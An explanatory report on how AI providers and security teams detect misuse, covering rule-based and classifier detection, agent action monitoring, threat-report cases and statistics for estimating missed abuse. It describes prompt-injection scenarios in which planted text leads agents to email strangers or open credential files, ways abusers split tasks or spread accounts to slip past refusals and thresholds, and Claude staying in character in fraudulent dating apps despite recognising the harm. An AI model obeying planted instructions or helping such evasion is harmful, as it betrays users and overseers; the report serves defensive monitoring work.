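Some classifiers appear to have learned to flag particular words, much as a phrase list does. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on *NotInject*, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The false-alarm rate of the classifier Granite rose from 1.8% on prompts with one such word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Two of the other classifiers raised no false alarms, so training can avoid the problem.

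*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a milder result. It held back one type of jailbreak at a time from training, and the classifier missed 8% of attempts for the hardest type. This is an easier test than Fomin's because the held-back type was new to the classifier but came from the same dataset as the training data.

### Where text rules earn their place

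Text rules take so little compute that they can run on every input. Akav Labs reports a scan time of under a millisecond per request, without using a model. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, uses 58,674 such rules as a quick first check before running an add-on to see what it does.

The maintainers of Agent Threat Rules scanned 96,096 of these add-ons in April. The rules flagged about 1,300 (1.35%), at least 751 of which were malware. Nobody checked the unflagged add-ons, so the number missed is unknown. But the rules narrowed 96,096 add-ons to a number that a person can examine, and finding 751 malicious ones this way is very useful even if the rules missed as many again.

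An analyst can also see which words triggered a rule's alert and judge at once whether the alert was wrong, whereas a classifier usually gives only a score.

The third advantage is that rules can be written quickly after a new attack. On 11 May 2026, an automated Microsoft coding tool proposed test cases for two flaws in Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for building agents. Agent Threat Rules released two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later. The rules matched only two of the four test cases, and Microsoft had already published the flaws four days earlier. Collecting examples and retraining a classifier would probably have taken longer.

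### Watching what the model does

The travel company's email rule flags messages to unknown addresses. It matches an action rather than a prompt, so rewording the instruction doesn't help an attacker avoid it.

Runlayer sells a product that checks agents' tool calls. One of its rules matches attempts to create a code repository inside a system directory, such as the one that holds a computer's settings. Agents have little reason to do this, regardless of the prompt.

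The two types of rule detect different events. Suppose somebody plants an instruction in a hotel review:

| What happens | Wording rule | Email rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording, and the assistant ignores it | Alert | No alert |
| Familiar wording, and the assistant emails a stranger | Alert | Alert |
| New wording, and the assistant emails a stranger | No alert | Alert |
| New wording, and the assistant recommends a fraudulent hotel | No alert | No alert |

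A rule that matches the wording of prompts can reveal failed attempts, which may be the only warning before an attack succeeds. A rule that matches the model's actions raises an alert only after the model has started to follow the attacker's instructions, but that alert deserves a faster response. A team that runs both can give low priority to a suspicious phrase alone and high priority to the same phrase followed by the model emailing a stranger.

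Action rules also raise false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways to find AI agents that employees run without permission, using 12 agent sessions and 9 harmless ones. Some of the harmless sessions copied an agent's behaviour but contacted a different online service. Two sets of behavioural rules had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.77 because they couldn't identify which service a program was using. A detector that could identify the service made no mistakes, but with only nine harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 30%. It also can't detect an agent that uses a service it doesn't recognise.

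When the travel company's assistant emails a new hotel for a customer, a rule needs both the customer's request and the tool call to distinguish that email from a theft, so the company has to log both and be able to match them. A chatbot that only answers questions makes no tool calls, but it can still give a jailbreaker what they asked for or send a customer to a fraudulent hotel. The only record of either is the text of the conversation.

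## Abuse made of requests that look legitimate

A rule that examines one event at a time can raise an alert only if something in that event differs from permitted activity. An ordinary question sent with a stolen but valid API key looks the same as a question from the key's owner, so a rule that matched the thief's request would match the owner's requests too.

Correlation rules help by combining events that share a value, but only if the team chooses the right one. The blocked-prompt rule groups events by API key, so someone who spreads ten blocked prompts over ten keys never reaches its threshold. To catch that person, the team would have to group by something else the requests share, such as a payment card, a network address or the wording of the prompts. A company that rents a model has little of this information, so most of the evidence comes from threat reports by model providers.

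One of the most detailed reports is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they're a poor guide to how common each kind of abuse is.

### Stolen and resold access

In spring 2026, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, so its requests blended into the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

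If the travel company's key makes 5,000 requests a day and a thief adds 200, that 4% increase may be smaller than the difference between a Monday and a Sunday. But if the thief does the same with the keys of twenty unrelated companies, the provider receives 4,000 requests a day from one source. Only the provider can compare traffic across customers in this way. It can't rely on shared addresses alone, because honest customers often run software in the same data centre or use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's own address. A sudden change in the kind of work, such as a booking assistant's key producing code for break-ins, would be better evidence, but the provider has to examine prompts to notice it.

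If all the travel company's requests pass through one gateway, a simpler, single-event rule can flag any use of the provider key from another address. The rule will raise false alarms once developers also use the key from home, and it will miss a thief who sends requests through the gateway.

Resold access is harder to spot because the account has no honest owner whose habits the provider could compare against. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One customer drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The account was new, its email address was random, and its operator logged in through servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. Many honest subscribers also have new accounts and random email addresses, so the link to the banned group matters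 most.

Bans don't end this trade. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a different reseller platform and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator regained access within days.

### Copying a model through ordinary questions

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on a larger model's answers. It is a standard method, but a company that does it without permission can copy abilities that another company spent heavily to develop. Each request can be an ordinary coding or reasoning problem.

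Anthropic attributes unauthorised copying campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. It attributes the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. OpenAI has drawn attention to such copying since early 2025, and Google published an account of it in 2026. For four of its cases, Anthropic gives enough figures to calculate the average activity per account.

| Developer | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
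|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

An alert set at 500 requests per account per day would catch the average Alibaba account on that day but miss the average account in the other three campaigns. Lowering the threshold to five would catch the average account in all four, but it would also flag nearly every developer who uses the model for work.

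Repetition across accounts is a better signal. Alibaba's software added the same fixed instruction to every request. The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude's capabilities* reports that, in discussing earlier cases, Anthropic said the pattern becomes clear when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. To find it, a provider has to compare the text of requests across all its customers.

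Resellers make the comparison harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Grouping accounts by reseller would therefore include people who only wanted cheap access, and it wouldn't identify which developer was doing the distillation. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second group, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic competes with all these developers, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its attributions.

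### A harmful task in harmless pieces

An Iranian group spread its work over free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine in ten of the group's openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the group broke a project into small web-development jobs and continued them in later sessions.

Some abuse consists of tasks that look ordinary on their own. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods used Claude for price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which any purchasing department might need. The buyer's emails to suppliers concealed who would use the goods, while briefings for the buyer's director openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who had only the emails would see a vague customer. The provider has to keep both the emails and the briefings and connect them to uncover the purpose.

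Spreading a task across accounts also hides its size. The operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, using software that requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions per batch. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. That averages only three or four batches per account, which are much harder to notice than 100 batches in the same unusual format from one account.

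A request's format is weak evidence of abuse on its own. In Kenya, somebody used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and disguised them as the opinions of ordinary citizens. They used the same template to promote shops. A search for that format would find both campaigns, and probably also the work of advertisers who don't disguise their posts.

Sometimes the evidence of abuse isn't in the provider's logs. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, those characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, which would be allowed. The apps deceived users through advertising that promised every match was human, and Anthropic found that this deception was not visible in any exchange.

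The company also used other developers' models to suggest replies for hired staff and to edit profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that harmful activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some groups use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. No provider can combine its own records with a competitor's. Providers can exchange tips, but this means passing information about users between companies, often after the abuse has gone on for some time.

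### An AI agent with its user's permissions

An agent on an employee's computer usually works with that employee's permissions. If it follows instructions planted in a web page, the computer records an approved program opening a file that the employee is allowed to open.

Criminals have already exploited this kind of trust on servers. One group that Anthropic tracked planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that made it reveal its keys for several providers' models. The group attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days using similar methods.

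Elastic's rule for AI tools that access sensitive files shows how much a log from the employee's computer can reveal. The January 2026 version matches when a listed AI tool, such as `claude` or `cursor`, successfully opens, creates or changes any of a list of sensitive files, including browser password stores, cloud credentials and the settings files that a command shell reads when it starts. The only exception is one of Claude's own files on Windows, which has the same name as a sensitive browser file.

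The query checks only the program that touches the file, so it wouldn't match if the agent started a separate program to read it. The rule's description also lists private SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, as an example of what attackers seek, but their usual file names aren't on the list. Adding those names would fix that, but not the harder problem that no field records why the agent opened the file. A developer who asks for a new shortcut in the shell settings triggers the same alert as a planted instruction that changes those settings to keep an attacker's program running.

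A newer rule from Elastic (2026) starts with alerts that Elastic's security software has already raised about a program, then checks whether an AI tool appears among the program's recorded ancestors (the program that started it, the one that started that, and so on). If so, it raises a critical alert with a risk score of 99 out of 100. This can connect a separate program to the agent behind it and helps analysts decide which alerts to open first. But the rule needs an earlier alert, and an agent that copies a file with permitted programs may never cause one. Elastic lists prompt injection, malicious add-ons and tampered software as possible causes, and the query can't distinguish between them or rule out a developer's own request.

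The order of events can also help detect abuse. Detection.FYI lists a rule flagging AI tools that compress or encode data and then connect to the internet, on the grounds that legitimate AI work rarely includes this sequence. That assumption is doubtful for coding assistants, because developers routinely package and upload software.

Suppose two developers at the travel company use the same assistant:

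| Record | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| File log | The assistant opens `credentials` | The assistant opens `credentials` |
| Network log | It connects to the company's cloud provider | It connects to a file-sharing site that staff often use |
| Developer's request | Find out why the booking service can't log in | Summarise the manual for a software library |
| What the assistant read first | An error message | A web page with planted instructions |

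Elastic's file rule treats both sessions alike, and the network log provides only weak evidence. The last two rows distinguish the sessions, as they do in Expel's rule for planted PDFs. Those rows come from the assistant's session record, which the company would have to collect from every developer's computer, match to the file log and protect as carefully as its prompt logs.

### Attackers who run their own models

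All these methods require a provider that keeps records. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that criminals were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The warning followed what the agency called a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

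The provider still logs requests made through resold access, under the reseller's accounts. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer leaves the provider no account, payment or prompt to examine. A provider may also see the beginning of a project but not the rest. One consultant used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban didn't affect it.

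The organisations under attack still have their own logs. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that current hacking tools are noisy and easy to detect. Ordinary network detection rules should therefore catch many of these attacks, whichever model the attackers use. The NCSC cautions that future tools may be quieter. Anthropic has seen a Russian espionage group use AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it evaded detection, which makes rules that match features of a particular tool less useful. Fake news and dating scams may never involve a victim's network, so the remaining evidence is on social media, in app stores and with the people deceived.

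### How investigators found the cases

Anthropic explains how it found each of nine influence operations:

| How Anthropic found the operation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Its own investigations | 5 |
| "Internal detections" | 2 |
| A tip from an outside research group | 1 |
| A tip from OpenAI | 1 |

Anthropic doesn't say whether the internal detections were fixed rules or trained classifiers. Some of the five investigations may also have begun with an automatic alert, so software could have found anywhere from two to seven of the nine. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partners and public sources as starting points for investigations.

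People investigating a single alert can find a much larger problem. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Because the application named a military research institute, staff investigated further and found the platform behind the request, which served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

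OpenAI also relies on expert investigators. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of AI as a "force multiplier" for them. Their June 2025 report covered ten cases from three months of work.

### Scoring accounts, grouping conversations and reviewing transcripts

Account-level scoring adds up weak signals, such as a new account, a payment card shared with banned users and logins from a reseller's servers. Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy networks and tries to trace them to one organisation so it can ban them together.

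Deciding how widely to group accounts is difficult. Anthropic linked nine accounts to freelancers in Russia who were building software for attack drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Scoring each account on its own conversations would clear those eight, while scoring all nine as a group could get the owners of the eight banned for activity in the ninth.

Anthropic hasn't published a recall or false-alarm rate for its account-level methods. The closest figure comes from appeals. Between July and December 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the number of appeals. This figure covers bans for every reason, and it is a poor estimate of how often bans are mistaken because some wrongly banned people never appeal and some abusers do.

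Clustering groups conversations with similar content or structure. It works well for copying campaigns and fake-news factories, which produce many similar conversations, but less well for one person with an unusual project. A cluster justifies a closer look but doesn't prove abuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, so automatic bans would have mainly affected legitimate researchers.

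Model-based review gives a language model a conversation, or an account's whole history, and asks whether it shows abuse. This can catch harm that no phrase list describes. In a few of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A separate reviewer that could stop the conversation might have helped in those cases. In most of the exchanges, a reviewer would have needed to see the app's advertising to recognise the fraud.

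Even a reviewer who can read every message may not be able to judge intent. In two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become medicines or weapons. The biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets novices seeking help with known weapons. Anthropic concluded that when the requests are the same, no classifier can allow the beneficial work and block the harmful work. It wants to check who users are and where they work, and to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to approved users.

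### What monitoring costs in privacy

A provider can compare payment cards, login times and network addresses without reading conversations. Clustering and model-based review require the conversation text, and reviewing an account's history means storing that text for weeks or months.

Some customers use services with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide its content, and its customers continued to reach Claude through similar services after the May bans. Anthropic argues that some retention is necessary for the riskiest biological work. Limiting the requirement to that work would spare most customers, but a provider would first have to recognise which requests involve such work.

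Monitoring can also expose the data of people who never chose to use the provider. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One forwarded session contained working passwords for a Russian government database, and another held a technology company's internal plans. Anthropic's investigators learned this while tracing the copying. Those customers probably believed only the Chinese company had their data.

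Identity checks reduce the need to read conversations, but they require users to hand over documents that a thief could misuse. The checks can also fail. The group that attacked the thirty AI companies had used automation to pass identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and kept verified accounts for later use.

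## False alarms and estimates of missed abuse

Because abuse is rare, a provider that monitors all its traffic will get mostly false alerts, even from accurate rules, and will find it hard to estimate how much abuse it misses.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are abusive. Its rule has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless requests.

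| | Requests | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **10,089** | **989,911** |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, so precision is 0.9%. At five minutes an alert, reading one day's alerts would take about 840 hours. Raising recall to 100% would add ten real alerts and leave precision almost unchanged. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one harmless request in 11,000.

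Test results often hide this problem because test sets contain so many attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that unfold over several messages. It had 90.8% recall, a 1.20% false-alarm rate and 81.5% precision, which the paper treats as good enough for production use. But 588 of the 10,654 test conversations, about one in eighteen, were attacks. If only 100 in a million conversations were attacks, the same detector's precision would be about 0.75%.

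False alarms are even more likely in long sessions, because a monitor that rechecks a session as it grows can raise one at each check. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session with 500 checks would have a 39% chance of at least one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) therefore tested its monitor on 3,217 harmless sessions, some as long as 1.02 million tokens.

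If a second check on flagged requests also had 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first rule's, it would leave 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, but the second check would miss nine more cases. The actual gain would be smaller if both checks read the same text, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

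Ordinary security teams face similar odds. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites measurements from one security operations centre (SOC) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. Analysts can't read everything at that volume. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that analysts in many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts.

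### Exclusions that nobody removes

Teams usually fix a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't raise an alert. To reduce the alerts that the travel company's email rule raises for new hotels, the team could exclude any address that contains the word "hotel", but an attacker can register such an address in minutes. Excluding the suppliers on a list that staff maintain would be safer, because an attacker would first have to get onto the list. Either change would shorten the alert queue by the next day, but the team would get no sign of the attacks that the rule now misses.

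*The Exclusion Ratchet* measures what happens to exclusions over time. It uses nine years of changes to SigmaHQ's public rules, with 8,234 revisions that altered what a rule matches, across 2,355 rules. A program compared each version of a rule with the next and recorded a new exclusion when the set of excluded values grew and the rule didn't also start to match something new. It had to count individual values because 31% of the additions only lengthened an existing list, which leaves the rule's structure unchanged.

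Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years, adjusting for those too recent to have lasted that long.

One rule shows how this happens without carelessness. It raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies, because ransomware often tampers with those copies before it encrypts files. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded every program in the two standard "Program Files" folders. The rule's comments include a request that users replace those folders with the specific programs they run. The exclusion was still there in April 2026, and every company that downloads the rule also gets the exclusion.

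The study found no sign that maintainers reconsider an exclusion sooner when no other rule covers the same ATT&CK technique (p = 0.49). It takes this as evidence that nobody weighs exclusions by their consequences, which slightly overstates the result. Only 71 exclusions were on rules that were the sole cover for a technique, and maintainers removed 8 of them (11%), compared with 175 of the other 1,268 (14%). With so few removals in the first group, the test could have missed a moderate difference. It is still plausible, as the study suggests, that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review.

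Some exclusions weaken detection far more than others. Of the excluded file paths and names, 64.1% were ones that an attacker without special privileges could match, usually by choosing the right file name. The study recommends starting with the 12.3% that are both easy to match and broad, such as whole folders. It recommends no changes to the 18.4% that name one file in a protected place.

The study examined a public rule collection, not a working SOC, and included no attacker activity. Companies add their own exclusions to SigmaHQ's, so their rules may be narrower than those in the study. Adding an exclusion doesn't change a rule's technique label, so the heatmap stays the same.

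### Alerts from AI tools

AI coding agents put new pressure on teams to add exclusions, because the agents do things that older rules associate with intruders. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. Both figures are widely quoted, but Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells software that sorts alerts automatically and so benefits when false alarms are common.

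Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers and classed 73,000 of them (0.43%) as related to AI. It judged 5.8% of these to be genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, to be real attacks. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own AI agent.

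The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop program triggered a false ransomware alert at several customers. Another source of false alarms was a developer's agent setting up a command shell, which caused a single rule at one customer to produce 55% of all the alerts in the study with a "critical" verdict.

The growth figure is less certain. Fishbein applies the 685% first to the share of alerts related to AI and later to their number, which would rise at the same rate only if the total number of alerts stayed constant. Intezer also took on new customers during the period, which would raise the number even if no company used AI more. The 94.1% depends on Intezer's own verdicts. Its software closed 81.7% of the alerts, about 60,000, without an analyst seeing them. If 1% of those verdicts were wrong, the 600 mistakes would outnumber the 15 attacks it found.

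Fishbein advises companies to tune the noisiest old rules first. This is sensible, but a team that excludes any program called `codex.exe` also silences the rule for a real agent that is following planted instructions. Fishbein also suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. The team can then base exclusions on that environment, which is better than relying on a file name.

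### Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic

The 10 missed requests in the first example are among 989,911 that raised no alert. The most direct way to look for them is to read a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged requests and find no abuse. If a share $p$ of the unflagged traffic were abusive, the chance of finding none in $n$ samples would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible:

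$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 samples this is 0.1%, or about 1,000 requests in a million. The rule caught 90 cases, so if it missed 1,000, its recall would be 8%. The clean sample is therefore consistent with a recall from 8% to 100%. In the example, where the true number missed is 10, the reviewers would have only about a 3% chance of finding any of them. To show that the rule misses no more than about 10 in a million, they would have to read 300,000 requests without finding any abuse.

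A provider can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling where abuse is more likely. If 50,000 of the requests came from accounts less than a week old, and reviewers found no abuse in a sample of 3,000 of them, the provider could estimate that at most about 50 abusive requests were missed in that group. The sample would not measure missed abuse among older accounts. The method also relies on reviewers recognising abuse, which they might not do with the fake bank messages.

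*Telling FIBS* (2026) checked labels by having an AI model reread random samples of training data, to show that at most 5% of each group was mislabelled. At 95% confidence, 59 error-free samples are enough to establish a 5% limit for one group, but a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* used the same method to estimate its own recall, and its result shows how fragile such estimates are. The author hand-labelled a sample of revisions that the program hadn't counted as new exclusions, found a few misses and scaled them up to estimate a recall of 91%. The largest group contained 5,861 revisions, but the author could decide only 13 of those sampled from it, none of them a miss. By the formula above, up to 21% of that group, or about 1,200 revisions, could be misses, which would lower recall to roughly 50%. The true figure is probably much closer to 91%, because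 the program was designed to put revisions in that group when it detected no change in their exclusions. The 13 samples add little evidence for this.

The largest published review of AI traffic checked all the input from one group of users instead of a random sample. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on conversations that outside contractors held with its models to produce training feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the setting responsible also turned off the logging that would have led to a review. Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had typed, across about 133 million exchanges.

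Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, 378 came from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 came from neither source. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They read only flagged transcripts, so the check shows how often Sonnet raised a false alarm but not how often it missed abuse. Even if they had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found no abuse, there could still have been about 133,000 abusive exchanges among those they had not read.

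### Comparing two detectors

A second method uses the overlap between two detectors. Suppose one finds 60 cases of abuse, another finds 40, and 20 cases are on both lists. The second detector found 20 of the first detector's 60 cases, so its recall seems to be one third. If its 40 cases are a third of the total, there are 120 in all:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

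Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of cases on both. Together the detectors found 80 different cases, which leaves about 40 that neither found. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers gives a total of 118 cases. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

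The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The table shows how the estimate changes when this assumption is false or when a list contains false alarms.

| Situation | First list | Second list | Both | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detectors, 120 cases | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Same, plus 80 cases that neither can detect | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
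| Both favour the same easy cases, 120 in all | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Each specialises in different cases, 120 in all | 60 | 40 | 10 | 150 | 30 |
| Ten entries on the first list are false alarms, 100 real cases | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The second row is the dangerous one for AI monitoring. Suppose both detectors read only text and 80 attacks arrive as words inside photos. Neither list contains any of the 80, so the numbers match the first row and don't reveal the problem. In the third row, both detectors tend to catch the easy cases, which enlarges the overlap and also makes the estimate too low. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked mathematical text, discusses the opposite error. Two methods of finding links between parts of the text seldom found the same link, because an author can refer to a result by its label or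 its name and doesn't need both. That inflates the estimated total, as false matches do.

Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The paper used it to estimate how many actions were missing from every log, not how much abuse was missed, but the arithmetic is the same. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run, and shut down for 15 to 45 seconds the two programs that forwarded the logs. A separate ledger kept the true count.

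Comparing the logs with the final state of the system (the records and messages left by the agent's actions) gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, most of them apparently caused by the test laptop going to sleep or running low on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, or 90%. Comparing only the two logs with each other gave an interval that contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost the same actions in the same outage, so their remaining records matched closely.

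In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs lose about a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. So a team can't tell from the estimate whether it is wrong, and has to know how its detectors work and what could make them fail together. For the travel company, a phrase filter and a prompt classifier would be a poor pair because both read the same prompts. The classifier and a list of customer complaints would be better, although customers don't notice every fraud.

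*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains, for disease registers, that making one of the two lists a random sample guarantees independence. This method works when a condition is fairly common. If 100 in a million requests were abusive, a random sample of 3,000 would usually contain none, so the two lists would have no overlap to calculate with.

OpenAI has made an informal comparison of this kind for the coding agents its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others. Because the monitor caught everything on the employees' list, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed cases. That estimate may be too low, since employees probably report the blatant cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI also says that less than 0.1% of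 this traffic is outside the monitor's coverage, but the monitor could still miss many cases in the traffic it reads.

### Planting test cases

The third method gets around the rarity of abuse by planting abusive requests in live traffic. If a team plants 50 and the rule flags 45, its recall on those requests is 90%. If the rule also caught 90 real cases, the team can estimate that there were 100 in total, provided that real abuse resembles the planted requests. If there were another 50 real cases of a type nobody had planted, and the rule caught none of them, its true recall would be 60% (90 of 150).

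Even on a test set of planted abuse, an average catch rate can hide the types of abuse a detector misses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* staged attacks that tried to get a model to carry out 88 harmful behaviours. Without the monitor, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged, so the monitor caught about 93% of the successes. But it missed at least one success for 16 of the 88 behaviours.

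Anthropic regularly plants test cases. Its first risk report, from February 2026, describes sending identical sets of prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that the filters block the same content on all three. A harmful prompt that got through on all three would pass this check, because it tests only whether the filters are consistent. The contractors' conversations were running without filters at the time. The test prompts didn't reveal this because nobody had thought to send any to the contractor platforms, which the February report did not cover as a source of risk.

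Paying outsiders to invent test cases produces a wider range of them. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new method that gets around its biological filters on any question, and says more than 100 people a month have taken part on average. These testers work from eight set questions, so they try many ways of asking for a narrow range of harm.

### What providers report

No major AI provider appears to publish a miss rate for abuse on its live traffic. Providers publish figures that are easier to obtain, such as refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of production traffic. If 100 of every million requests were abusive, at least 3,700 of the 3,800 refusals would be false alarms. The refusal rate doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

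Other figures count what a provider caught. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material and related offences to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against fingerprints of known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. The overlap between the two methods can't be used to estimate how much material was missed, because the classifier's count covers only files that the fingerprints don't match. Anthropic could run the classifier on the known files, and the share it recognised would be a rough guide to its recall on new ones.

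Anthropic has described a system that could have produced something close to a miss rate. In addition to its real-time filters, it ran classifiers over stored conversations. These classifiers had more time and computing power, so they could be more accurate. In 2025 the company said this might let it measure how often people were finding jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made the work a lower priority because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough".
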